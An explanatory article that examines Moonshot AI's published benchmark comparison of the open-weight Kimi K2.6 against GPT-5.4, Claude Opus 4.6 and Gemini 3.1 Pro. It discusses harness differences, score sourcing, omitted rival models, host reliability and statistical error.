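# Kimi K2.6 benchmark results against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro

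## The models and the published results

Kimi K2.6 is a large language model that Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026. Moonshot is a Beijing company that Yang Zhilin founded with two university friends in March 2023. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it on their own hardware.

Moonshot AI's release post, *Kimi K2.6*, includes a table comparing the new model's benchmark scores with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. The other three models are closed, so outsiders can use them only through the maker's service. A business that could get the same quality from an open-weight model would no longer have to send its data to one of these companies or pay their prices. K2.6 beats all three on three benchmarks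 and trails at least one of them on every other benchmark where they have scores.

### The four models

According to Moonshot's model card on Hugging Face, *Kimi K2.6*, the model has 1 trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them for each token. (A token is the unit in which models read and write text and providers charge for it, roughly a short word or part of one.) Most of the model consists of small networks called experts, with 384 in each layer that has them. Each token goes through eight selected experts and one more that handles every token. Running the model therefore takes about as much arithmetic as running a 32-billion-parameter model, but the machine has to hold all 1 trillion parameters in memory. Moonshot distributes most of them compressed to four bits each. Even at that size they need at least half a terabyte, so running the open model requires a server.

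K2.6 accepts text, images and video but answers only in text. A separate component of 400 million parameters converts images and video into a form the main network can process. The model's context window, the amount of text it can hold at once, is 262,144 tokens. It has the same design as its predecessor, Kimi K2.5, released in January, and Moonshot has not disclosed what it changed in the training.

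Kimi K2.6 is released under the MIT licence, which permits nearly any use, with one added condition that affects few companies. The Decoder's *Open-weight Kimi K2.6 takes on GPT-5.4 …* reports that a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must show the name "Kimi K2.6" in its interface.

The three closed models were all less than three months old when K2.6 appeared. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, and Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February, the date of SiliconANGLE's *Google introduces Gemini 3.1 Pro model for advanced reasoning tasks* (2026). OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.4 gave paying users three more months with the previous model, until 5 June, which puts the release in early March. All three models accept up to a million tokens, nearly four times as many as K2.6, though this was still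 a trial feature in Opus 4.6. Anthropic had also published test results for Opus 4.6's successor, Opus 4.7, by the time K2.6 came out, but Moonshot left that model out of its table.

K2.6 costs much less per token than GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Moonshot charges $0.95 per million input tokens and $4.00 per million output tokens, according to *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs*. OpenAI charges $2.50 and $15 for GPT-5.4, and Anthropic charges $5 and $25 for Opus 4.6. A model that writes three times as many tokens to finish a job would lose most of this price advantage.

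Within weeks of K2.6's release, Moonshot raised $2 billion at a valuation above $20 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Open-source AI developer Moonshot AI raises $2B at $20B+ valuation*, 2026). Kimi K3 replaced K2.6 as the company's best model in July (Gordon, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, 2026).

### How a model gets a score

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as one test with a defined input and a criterion for success, a trial as one attempt at a task, and a grader as whatever decides if the attempt succeeded. In SWE-Bench Verified, the model receives a report of a fault in real Python software and edits the code to fix it. The grader then runs the software's own tests, and the attempt succeeds only if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests that passed before still pass. Most scores are the percentage of tasks solved, and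 a "point" is one percentage point.

Models can succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next, so some benchmarks run each task several times, and the score then depends heavily on the scoring rule. Pass@3 is the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, and pass^3 is the chance that all three do. A model that succeeds 75% of the time on each attempt has a pass@3 of about 98% and a pass^3 of about 42%. Moonshot reports both for Claw Eval, a set of jobs for an automated assistant, where K2.6 scores 80.9 on pass@3 and 62.3 on pass^3. Pass@3 is more useful to someone who can check the work and ask again, and pass^3 to someone who wants to leave the assistant unsupervised.

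Current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the customer can control how much. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* calls the setting reasoning effort and lists levels from "none" to "xhigh"; lower levels are faster and use fewer tokens. Moonshot's table has GPT-5.4 at xhigh, Opus 4.6 at max and Gemini 3.1 Pro at high. K2.6 ran with its thinking mode on. These settings are favorable to the closed models. Opus 4.6 defaults to one level below max, so a customer who keeps the default is not using the configuration in the table.

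On many of the benchmarks, the model also has tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs Python code. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a language model can only write a request to use a tool. Other software, called the harness, has to carry out the request, return the result and decide when the task is over. Anthropic writes that when testing such a system, "we're evaluating the harness and the model working together". The same model can therefore get different scores on the same benchmark if the harness is different.

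### The scores

Moonshot sorts its results into four groups. It uses "agentic" for tasks in which the model works through many steps with tools. Bold marks the best score in each row that has at least one closed model. An asterisk marks a score that Moonshot measured itself for another company's model, and a dash means Moonshot gave no score.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
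|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agentic* | | | | | |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert-level questions, with search and code | **54.0** | 52.1 | 53.0 | 51.4 |
| BrowseComp | Hard-to-find facts on the web | 83.2 | 82.7 | 83.7 | **85.9** |
| BrowseComp, agent swarm | The same, with many copies of the model in parallel | 86.3 | – | – | – |
| DeepSearchQA (F1) | Research questions, with partial credit | **92.5** | 78.6 | 91.3 | 81.9 |
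| DeepSearchQA (accuracy) | The same, fully right answers only | **83.0** | 63.7 | 80.6 | 60.2 |
| WideSearch (item F1) | Collecting many facts into a table | 80.8 | – | – | – |
| Toolathlon | Multi-step jobs in real applications | 50.0 | **54.6** | 47.2 | 48.8 |
| MCPMark | Jobs in outside services through a standard connection | 55.9 | **62.5**\* | 56.7\* | 55.9\* |
| Claw Eval (pass^3) | Assistant jobs, all three attempts succeed | 62.3 | 60.3 | **70.4** | 57.8 |
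| Claw Eval (pass@3) | The same, at least one attempt succeeds | 80.9 | 78.4 | 82.4 | **82.9** |
| APEX-Agents | Long tasks from professional services | 27.9 | **33.3** | 33.0 | 32.0 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a desktop computer | 73.1 | **75.0** | 72.7 | – |
| *Coding* | | | | | |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Technical jobs at a command line | 66.7 | 65.4\* | 65.4 | **68.5** |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software projects | **58.6** | 57.7 | 53.4 | 54.2 |
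| SWE-Bench Multilingual | Software faults in several languages | 76.7 | – | **77.8** | 76.9\* |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software faults in Python projects | 80.2 | – | **80.8** | 80.6 |
| SciCode | Code for scientific research | 52.2 | 56.6 | 51.9 | **58.9** |
| OJBench (Python) | Programming-contest problems | 60.6 | – | 60.3 | **70.7** |
| LiveCodeBench (v6) | Recent programming-contest problems | 89.6 | – | 88.8 | **91.7** |
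| *Reasoning and knowledge* | | | | | |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions, no tools | 34.7 | 39.8 | 40.0 | **44.4** |
| AIME 2026 | School mathematics competition | 96.4 | **99.2** | 96.7 | 98.3 |
| HMMT, February 2026 | School mathematics competition | 92.7 | **97.7** | 96.2 | 94.7 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | Olympiad problems with short answers | 86.0 | **91.4** | 75.3 | 91.0\* |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90.5 | 92.8 | 91.3 | **94.3** |
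| *Vision* | | | | | |
| MMMU-Pro | Academic questions with images | 79.4 | 81.2 | 73.9 | **83.0**\* |
| MMMU-Pro, with Python | The same, with code | 80.1 | 82.1 | 77.3 | **85.3**\* |
| CharXiv (reasoning) | Charts from research papers | 80.4 | **82.8**\* | 69.1 | 80.2\* |
| CharXiv, with Python | The same, with code | 86.7 | **90.0**\* | 84.7 | 89.9\* |
| MathVision | Mathematics problems with figures | 87.4 | **92.0**\* | 71.2\* | 89.8\* |
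| MathVision, with Python | The same, with code | 93.2 | **96.1**\* | 84.6\* | 95.7\* |
| BabyVision | Basic visual puzzles | 39.8 | 49.7 | 14.8 | **51.6** |
| BabyVision, with Python | The same, with code | 68.5 | **80.2**\* | 38.4\* | 68.3\* |
| V\*, with Python | Small details in large images | 96.9 | **98.4**\* | 86.4\* | 96.9\* |

### Best open model, or best model?

On Zuo's launch page *Kimi K2.6*, on the product-listing site Product Hunt, a commenter who calls K2.6 "our latest open-source model" lists seven scores under the words "Open-source SOTA" (state of the art), a claim to lead the open-weight models. Three are from the agentic group: 54.0 on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, 83.2 on BrowseComp and 50.0 on Toolathlon. Two are for coding, 58.6 on SWE-Bench Pro and 76.7 on SWE-Bench Multilingual, and two are for vision with Python, 93.2 on MathVision and 86.7 on CharXiv.

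K2.6 beats all three closed models on only two of the seven benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam with tools and SWE-Bench Pro. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are ahead on SWE-Bench Multilingual and BrowseComp, GPT-5.4 on Toolathlon, and both GPT-5.4 and Gemini on the two vision tests. None of this contradicts the claim as the commenter worded it, but Moonshot's table is odd evidence for it. The table shows that K2.6 isn't the best model overall, but it can't show whether K2.6 is the best open one, because the only other open-weight model in it is Moonshot's own K2.5.

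The release post is worded more loosely. It uses the phrase "state-of-the-art coding", which doesn't mention open models. Above the full table, it lists ten selected benchmarks, and K2.6 comes first on three. None are from the reasoning and knowledge group, where K2.6 does worst.

Moonshot also describes some long unattended runs. In one, K2.6 wrote and tuned code in Zig, a little-used programming language, to run a small language model on a Mac. Over more than 12 hours and 4,000 tool calls, it raised the speed from about 15 to about 193 tokens per second. In another, it spent 13 hours reworking the core of an open-source trading system and more than doubled its throughput. If the accounts are right, K2.6 can keep working on a task for half a day. The runs don't help compare it with the closed models, because Moonshot chose the examples and reports no closed model's attempt at the same tasks.

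Press coverage focused mostly on the comparison with closed models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi-K2.6 model with 1T parameters, attention optimizations* (2026), Moonshot said that K2.6 beat GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 or came within a few points of them in most tests. The table supports this. If "a few" means three, K2.6 is ahead or within that margin on 16 of the 27 rows that have a GPT-5.4 score and on 27 of the 31 that have an Opus 4.6 score. The article's example omits important context. It gives K2.6's score of 54 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,500 doctorate-level questions from more than 100 fields, without saying that the models had tools. Without tools, K2.6 scores 34.7, the lowest of the four models.

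### Counting wins

Of the table's 33 rows, 31 include at least one closed model. K2.6 is first in four of them, and two of those four are measures of the same benchmark, DeepSearchQA. GPT-5.4 is first in 13, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 11 and Opus 4.6 in three. Taking the closed models one at a time, K2.6 wins this many rows:

| Group | Against GPT-5.4 | Against Claude Opus 4.6 | Against Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
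| Agentic | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 9, 1 tie |
| Coding | 2 of 3 | 5 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Vision | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9, 1 tie |
| All rows | 8 of 27 | 20 of 31 | 8 of 30, 2 ties |

The Decoder reported that K2.6 keeps pace on coding and agent benchmarks but falls behind on pure reasoning and vision. That is about right for the comparison with GPT-5.4. It is wrong about vision for Opus 4.6, which K2.6 beats on every vision row. It also overstates K2.6's coding results relative to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which K2.6 beats on one of seven coding rows. Gemini beats K2.6 on 20 rows in total, more than GPT-5.4 or Opus 4.6 does, although the headlines were about GPT-5.4 and Claude.

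These totals are weak evidence of how the models compare. The 31 rows come from only 24 benchmarks, so some tests count twice. Vision accounts for nine of K2.6's 20 wins over Opus 4.6, and without the vision rows the two models are level at 11 wins each. Moonshot chose the benchmarks, and a table with more mathematics and fewer search tasks would have given K2.6 a worse record. Four of the seven coding rows have no GPT-5.4 score, so the "2 of 3" result is based on only three rows.

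A count of wins also leaves out the margins. K2.6 beats Opus 4.6 by 0.3 points on OJBench and by 30.1 on BabyVision with Python, and each counts as one win. Near the top of the scale, even a small margin can hide a large relative difference in failure rates. On AIME 2026, K2.6 trails GPT-5.4 by only 2.8 points, but it fails on 3.6% of the problems, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4.

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the harness moved SWE-Bench Verified results by up to 11% for GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, and by up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model. In Moonshot's table, K2.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 score within 0.6 points of one another on that benchmark, so the two losses counted for K2.6 there could easily have been wins with a different harness.

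## Checking where each score comes from

If a change of harness can turn a loss into a win, two scores in the same row are comparable only when the tests were run under similar conditions. To check this, a reader needs to know who ran each test, which harness the model used, how much reasoning effort it used, which version of the tasks it was given, and how many runs were averaged. The footnotes to Moonshot's table include perhaps half of this information. Readers have to look for the rest in the documents Moonshot copied the scores from, and sometimes it isn't there either.

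### Moonshot's footnotes

Moonshot ran every K2.6 test itself. It also tested the closed models under the same conditions to get 24 of their 88 scores, and marked those 24 with asterisks. It took the other 64 from what it calls "official reports".

That phrase covers more than each company's report on its own model. The IMO-AnswerBench scores for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 come from a post about GLM-5.1, a model from another Chinese company, Z.ai. The DeepSearchQA scores for all three closed models come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a document describing that model's test results and risks. On DeepSearchQA accuracy, K2.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 19.3 points and Gemini by 22.8, but leads Anthropic's own Opus 4.6 by only 2.4. A company has more reason to find the best setup for its own model than for a competitor's, though this doesn't prove that Anthropic handicapped the other models.

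The GPT-5.4 column has 19 scores without an asterisk. Nine of them match OpenAI's launch announcement: both Humanity's Last Exam scores, both MMMU-Pro scores, BrowseComp, Toolathlon, OSWorld-Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and GPQA-Diamond. Three more are the DeepSearchQA and IMO-AnswerBench scores. The remaining seven (two for Claw Eval, and one each for APEX-Agents, SciCode, AIME 2026, HMMT and BabyVision without Python) aren't in OpenAI's announcement, and Moonshot names no source for them. They may come from leaderboards kept by the benchmarks' makers, which would be a good source, but readers have to find the harness and the number of runs themselves.

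Eighteen of the 24 asterisks are in the vision group, and none is in the four rows where K2.6 comes first. In those four rows, Moonshot compared its own run of K2.6 with somebody else's runs of the other models. Moonshot therefore didn't win them by running its competitors' models badly, but the harnesses probably differed in the rows that matter most for the headline. Moonshot ran all four models itself in only five rows (MCPMark, V\*, BabyVision with Python and the two MathVision rows), and K2.6 isn't first in any of them.

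The harness is the hardest item to establish, because Moonshot describes K2.6's tools for most of the agentic and coding tests but doesn't describe the tools behind the scores it copied. Smaller settings also affect scores. OpenAI first reported 64.7 on OSWorld-Verified for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and later reported 74.0 after adding an option that kept screenshots at their original resolution.

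Moonshot used the full set of Humanity's Last Exam, where K2.6 scores 54.0 with tools. On the questions without images, K2.6 scores 55.5. This 1.5-point difference is larger than K2.6's 1.0-point lead over Opus 4.6, so comparing a text-only score with a full-set score can put the models in the wrong order. On APEX-Agents, Moonshot ran 452 of the 480 public tasks because some of the others depend on outside software. It doesn't state whether the closed models' scores cover the same 452.

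Published scores can also change. Anthropic first reported a score of 53.1 for Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. It lowered the score to 53.0 after a better method of detecting cheating flagged three more answers, according to the changelog of the Opus 4.6 system card (Anthropic, 2026). Moonshot uses the corrected score.

Moonshot averaged its coding scores over ten runs and its vision scores over three. It doesn't say how many runs it used for most of the agentic and reasoning tests, so the random error in those scores is harder to judge.

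### GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0

Moonshot lists GPT-5.4 at 65.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, marked with an asterisk, just below K2.6's 66.7. OpenAI reports 75.1 for the same model at the same reasoning effort, xhigh, which is almost ten points higher. With OpenAI's number, GPT-5.4 would have come first in the row, 8.4 points ahead of K2.6.

The benchmark has 89 technical tasks that a model must do by typing commands into a terminal, a text window for controlling a computer. Epoch AI describes a task as a folder with an instruction, a software environment and a test script. The model works in the environment until it finishes or runs out of time, and the script then checks the result. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* gives the example of training a text classifier on Yelp reviews. The classifier must be smaller than 150 megabytes and reach an accuracy of at least 0.62 on unseen reviews. A model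 that passes only some of the checks gets no credit. In an audit of the benchmark, *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that only 5% of attempts at this task succeeded across the models and harnesses they tried.

Moonshot's row label gives its harness as Terminus-2, a plain harness that the benchmark's makers provide as a common baseline. OpenAI doesn't name its harness in the announcement, but a personal blog's comparison, *Opus 4.6 vs GPT Codex 5.3 vs GPT 5.4*, identifies it as Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. A page of notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, also titled *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, warns that OpenAI used "a specialized harness" and that its score is therefore not directly comparable. Neither source is from OpenAI, but other people's measurements are consistent with both. Wizwand's *Agentic Task Completion on Terminal-Bench All 2*,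 which collects published results, lists GPT-5.4 under seven harnesses at high effort, one step below xhigh, with scores from 47.2 to 77.0. Codex scores nine points higher than Terminus-2.

| Source of the score | Harness | Reasoning effort for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Codex, by others' accounts | xhigh | 75.1 | – |
| Moonshot | Terminus-2 | xhigh | 65.4 | 66.7 |
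| Vals AI | Terminus-2 | xhigh | 58.4 | 57.3 |
| Wizwand | Codex | high | 71.9 | – |
| Wizwand | Terminus-2 | high | 62.9 | – |
| Wizwand | opencode | high | 47.2 | – |

Buchanan and colleagues found a gap of about 20 points between GPT-5.4's scores with Codex and Terminus-2, and they traced most of it to the time limit on each task. More than half of all failed attempts in their tests ended because time ran out, and most of the gap closed when they extended the limits to 32 times the normal length. GPT-5.4 can apparently do most of the same jobs in either harness, but with Terminus-2 it often doesn't finish in time. The ten points should matter much less to someone who can leave a job running overnight than to someone who is waiting at the keyboard.

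Moonshot's scores, 66.7 for K2.6 and 65.4 for GPT-5.4, show that the models are about level in the same plain harness. This is the useful comparison for a company that plans to build its own software around whichever model it picks. OpenAI's 75.1 is what a developer might get from GPT-5.4 together with Codex. Comparing it with K2.6's 66.7 is unfair because GPT-5.4 ran in its maker's harness and K2.6 in a generic one. A fair comparison would need a score for K2.6 in the best harness available for it, which Moonshot did not publish.

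Moonshot said it reran only benchmarks "without publicly available scores", but OpenAI's score on this test had been public since March. The best defence is that the row is explicitly about Terminus-2, and no official GPT-5.4 score existed for that harness. But Moonshot was less strict about matching harnesses on SWE-Bench Pro, where it set OpenAI's 57.7 beside a K2.6 score from its in-house harness. This looks more like inconsistency than cherry-picking. Although Moonshot replaced OpenAI's number where it beat K2.6 and kept it where K2.6 was ahead, rerunning GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro would probably have widened K2.6's lead. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports 50.5 for GPT-5.4 with Terminus-2 and 54.7 with Codex, both below OpenAI's figure.

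Scores can differ even when tests use the same harness. Vals AI and Moonshot both used Terminus-2, but K2.6 scored 9.4 points lower in Vals AI's test. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 each scored seven points lower, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 1.1. In Vals AI's results, GPT-5.4 leads K2.6 by one task out of 89, so the two are level again, but Gemini's lead over K2.6 grows from 1.8 points to about ten.

One likely cause is a setting called preserve thinking, which keeps the model's earlier reasoning available during a task. Moonshot turned it on for this test. According to the model card on Hugging Face, it improves K2.6's performance as a coding agent but is off by default. Time and memory limits are another possible cause. In *Thanks for the Strong Improvements in Coding and Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Hugging Face user mfzzzzzz asked Moonshot whether it had strictly followed each task's limits and whether it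 could share its logs. Moonshot's footnotes don't address either question.

The tasks themselves had faults too. Buchanan and colleagues found that 28 of the 89 needed repair. In 16 of them the instruction and the test disagreed. One test, for example, required the model to leave a database file unchanged down to the last byte, which the instruction never mentioned. Twelve tasks had broken because outside software or websites had changed since the release. (Some tasks had more than one fault.)

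After the repairs that became Terminal-Bench 2.1, success rates on five tasks rose from 15% or less to more than 50%. Those five tasks make up 5.6% of the benchmark, four times the margin between K2.6 and GPT-5.4 in Moonshot's table. The overall order of the 19 model-and-harness pairs barely changed, but some closely ranked pairs swapped places, and Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code climbed three. Scores on versions 2.0 and 2.1 therefore shouldn't be compared with each other.

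The choice of harness still affects scores in Terminal-Bench 2.1, the repaired version of the benchmark. On its official leaderboard, GPT-5.5, the successor to GPT-5.4, scores 83.4 with Codex and 78.2 with Terminus-2.

### How much the harness changes K2.6

K2.6's best harness is probably Moonshot's own coding agent, since Moonshot writes in the model card that K2.6 "works best with Kimi Code CLI". If Kimi Code raised K2.6's Terminal-Bench score as much as Codex raises GPT-5.4's, the missing comparison between the two models in those harnesses might be close.

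The one detailed test of this suggests the opposite. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) gave twelve models 321 questions from Japanese finance exams, first without tools and then with a terminal and web access. It ran the second test in up to three harnesses per model, three times each. The table shows K2.6 beside Moonshot's later models and the closed models.

| Model | No tools | Terminus-2 | mini-SWE-agent | Maker's own harness |
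|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 74.7 | 43.9 (Kimi Code) |
| Kimi K3 | 79.9 | 86.1 | 90.1 | 91.0 (Kimi Code) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.4 | 92.1 | 84.9 | 92.9 (Kimi Code) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.8 | 96.4 | 96.3 | 91.9 (Claude Code) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.6 | 97.3 | 96.8 | 97.0 (Codex) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.8 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 92.5 (Gemini CLI) |

K2.6's score varies by 30.8 points depending on the harness, while no other model in the study varies by more than 11. In Kimi Code, it scores 15 points lower than with no tools. The team sent K2.6's requests to Moonshot's own service, so a bad host can't be the reason. Each attempt had six hours, so time limits probably weren't the reason either.

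Sugiura and colleagues don't explain the result. They ran the test in autumn 2026 with a recent version of Kimi Code, and the two newer Kimi models got their best scores in it. Moonshot may have adapted the software to those models in ways that made it work less well with K2.6. If so, K2.6 could have done much better with April's version of Kimi Code, and the 43.9 isn't evidence against the model card's advice at the time. The score is still a reason for caution when running K2.6 in Kimi Code today.

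The closed models' scores changed by less than five points, but these models are newer than the ones in Moonshot's table and score so close to 100 that they have little room to change. We can't conclude from this study that closed models in general are less sensitive to the harness, because GPT-5.4's scores on Terminal-Bench range over 30 points.

### The opponents Moonshot left out

Two stronger closed models were already on sale when K2.6 came out. OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 Pro, which it sells for the most demanding work, alongside GPT-5.4. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, four days before K2.6 (The Next Web, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with benchmark-leading coding and agentic performance*, 2026). The Opus 4.7 scores below come from *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, longform.social's summary of Anthropic's system card. A dash means that neither OpenAI's announcement nor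 Moonshot's table has a score for that test.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 54.0 | 52.1 | 58.7 | 53.0 | 54.7 |
| BrowseComp | 83.2 | 82.7 | 89.3 | 83.7 | 79.3 |
| DeepSearchQA (F1) | 92.5 | 78.6 | – | 91.3 | 89.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 58.6 | 57.7 | – | 53.4 | 64.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 80.2 | – | – | 80.8 | 87.6 |

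If the table had included GPT-5.4 Pro and Opus 4.7, K2.6 would have kept only one of its three benchmark wins, DeepSearchQA. GPT-5.4 Pro would have won Humanity's Last Exam with tools, and Opus 4.7 would have won SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.4 Pro also scores 89.3 on BrowseComp, above the 86.3 that K2.6 reaches when many copies of it run as an agent swarm. Opus 4.7, though newer, does worse than Opus 4.6 on both search benchmarks. Comparing K2.6 with Opus 4.7 instead would have turned its narrow loss to Anthropic on BrowseComp into a 3.9-point win.

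Moonshot has a good case for leaving out GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI charges $30 per million input tokens and $180 per million output tokens for it, twelve times the price of GPT-5.4. The output price is 45 times what Moonshot charges for K2.6, so few customers will be choosing between the two. OpenAI also published Pro scores for only four rows of Moonshot's table, none of them in coding or vision, so Moonshot would have had to pay for the other tests or leave most of the column empty. However, Anthropic did compare its own model with Pro. ARY News' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.7 as its most intelligent public AI model* reported that Opus 4.7 fell slightly behind GPT-5.4 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. Without Pro in the table, a reader who sees K2.6 in first place on that row could reasonably assume that OpenAI doesn't sell a better model.

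Leaving out Opus 4.7 is harder to defend. The obvious excuse is lack of time, since Moonshot ran the tests for five of the Opus 4.6 scores itself and would have had to repeat them on Opus 4.7 within four days. Anthropic also warned that Opus 4.7 follows instructions more literally than earlier models and that users should adjust their prompts and harnesses for it, so a hurried test might have produced unfairly low scores.

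Moonshot could have copied the scores Anthropic had already published without running anything, though. It clearly had the system card, because it took the DeepSearchQA scores from there. The column would have been only partly filled, but the table already has gaps for GPT-5.4 in coding.

Price doesn't explain the choice of Opus 4.6 over Opus 4.7 either. Anthropic charges the same per token for both models, although Opus 4.7 can split the same text into up to 35% more tokens. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into one index. Its *Opus 4.7* (2026) reports a score of 57 for the new model, level with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 53 for Opus 4.6. By that measure, Moonshot compared K2.6 with the current best models from Google and OpenAI's ordinary line, but with a clearly weaker model from Anthropic. K2.6's 20 wins in 31 rows against Opus 4.6 became outdated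 faster than the rest of the table.

### Running the same weights on another host

For an open-weight model like K2.6, it also matters who ran the model. Many companies sell access to it on their own servers, and their customers may get worse results than Moonshot did from the same weights. Moonshot recommends its own service to anyone who wants to reproduce its scores.

A model's answers depend on its host as well as its parameters. The host sets the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, and may compress the parameters further to save memory. Its software also stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess all the text so far for each new token, and a bug in that store can spoil long answers while short ones look fine. In Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot says that users of an earlier model, K2 Thinking, kept reporting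 odd benchmark scores, and that wrong settings explained a large share of the cases. When Moonshot later tested other hosts, it found widespread differences from its own service.

Buchanan and colleagues ran K2.6 on Terminal-Bench through the host Together.ai with thinking mode on and a temperature of 0.6. The model card recommends 1.0 for thinking mode and 0.6 only when thinking is off. Many of the attempts also ran out of time. Their results are therefore a poor guide to how K2.6 performs with the recommended settings.

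Moonshot ran the benchmarks with the top-p setting at 1.0, which lets the model choose from every possible next token. But its model card recommends 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens, and Moonshot writes that its service enforces 0.95 in thinking mode. If that still holds for K2.6, a customer who follows the advice to use the official service can't exactly match the published conditions, though the effect is probably small.

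Together with K2.6, Moonshot released Kimi Vendor Verifier, a set of six checks for comparing a host with Moonshot's own service:

| Check | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|
| Settings test | A host that ignores or overrides required settings such as temperature |
| OCRBench | Basic faults in handling images, within about five minutes |
| MMMU-Pro | Errors in preparing images for the model |
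| AIME 2025 | Damage that appears only in long answers, from storage bugs or compression |
| Tool calls | Requests for tools at the wrong moments or in the wrong format |
| SWE-Bench | Faults that show up over a whole coding job |

A host has to pass the settings test before the other checks count. Moonshot publishes its own scores on three of the checks for comparison: 91.0 on OCRBench, 98.4 on AIME 2025 and 78.8 on the vision part of MMMU-Pro. The tool-call check matters most for long automated jobs, because small error rates add up. If 1% of a host's tool calls fail and the model never recovers from a failure, a job with 100 calls has a 37% chance of finishing.

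The whole set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, which a hosting company can easily afford but most customers can't. Moonshot plans a public leaderboard of hosts for everyone else. A good result would show that a host matches Moonshot's service, but not that Moonshot's benchmark table is right. Moonshot has kept the SWE-Bench check private because it depends on the company's own testing environment, so outsiders can't run the full set yet. The missing check is the closest to the coding work for which Moonshot mainly promotes the model.

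## Judging whether a lead is larger than chance

Even if two models run on reliable hosts with the same harness and settings, their scores differ partly by luck. A benchmark is a sample of the tasks its makers could have written, and a different sample might have suited one model better. A model can also pass a task on one attempt and fail it on another.

Statisticians call the typical size of this chance error the standard error. For a model that solves a share p of n tasks, with one attempt at each, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this formula:

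standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error formula used here assumes that the tasks are independent draws from a much larger pool. K2.6 scores 58.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks, so its standard error is √(0.586 × 0.414 / 731) = 0.018, or 1.8 points. About 95% of the time, a score falls within two standard errors of what the model would get on the whole pool. Halving the standard error requires four times as many tasks.

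The gap between two models' scores has a larger standard error than either score, because chance affects both. The gap's standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. The table applies this formula to ten rows of Moonshot's results. A plus sign means that K2.6 is ahead of the best closed model, and a minus sign means that it is behind.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Kimi K2.6 | Standard error | Gap to best closed model | Standard error of the gap |
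|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 2,500 | 54.0 | 1.0 | +1.0 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 1.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 2,500 | 34.7 | 1.0 | −9.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 1.4 |
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | 83.2 | 1.1 | −2.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 1.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 58.6 | 1.8 | +0.9 (GPT-5.4) | 2.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 500 | 80.2 | 1.8 | −0.6 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 2.5 |
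| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 300 | 76.7 | 2.4 | −1.1 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 3.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 90.5 | 2.1 | −3.8 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 2.7 |
| MCPMark | 127 | 55.9 | 4.4 | −6.6 (GPT-5.4) | 6.2 |
| Toolathlon | 108 | 50.0 | 4.8 | −4.6 (GPT-5.4) | 6.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 66.7 | 5.0 | −1.8 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 7.0 |

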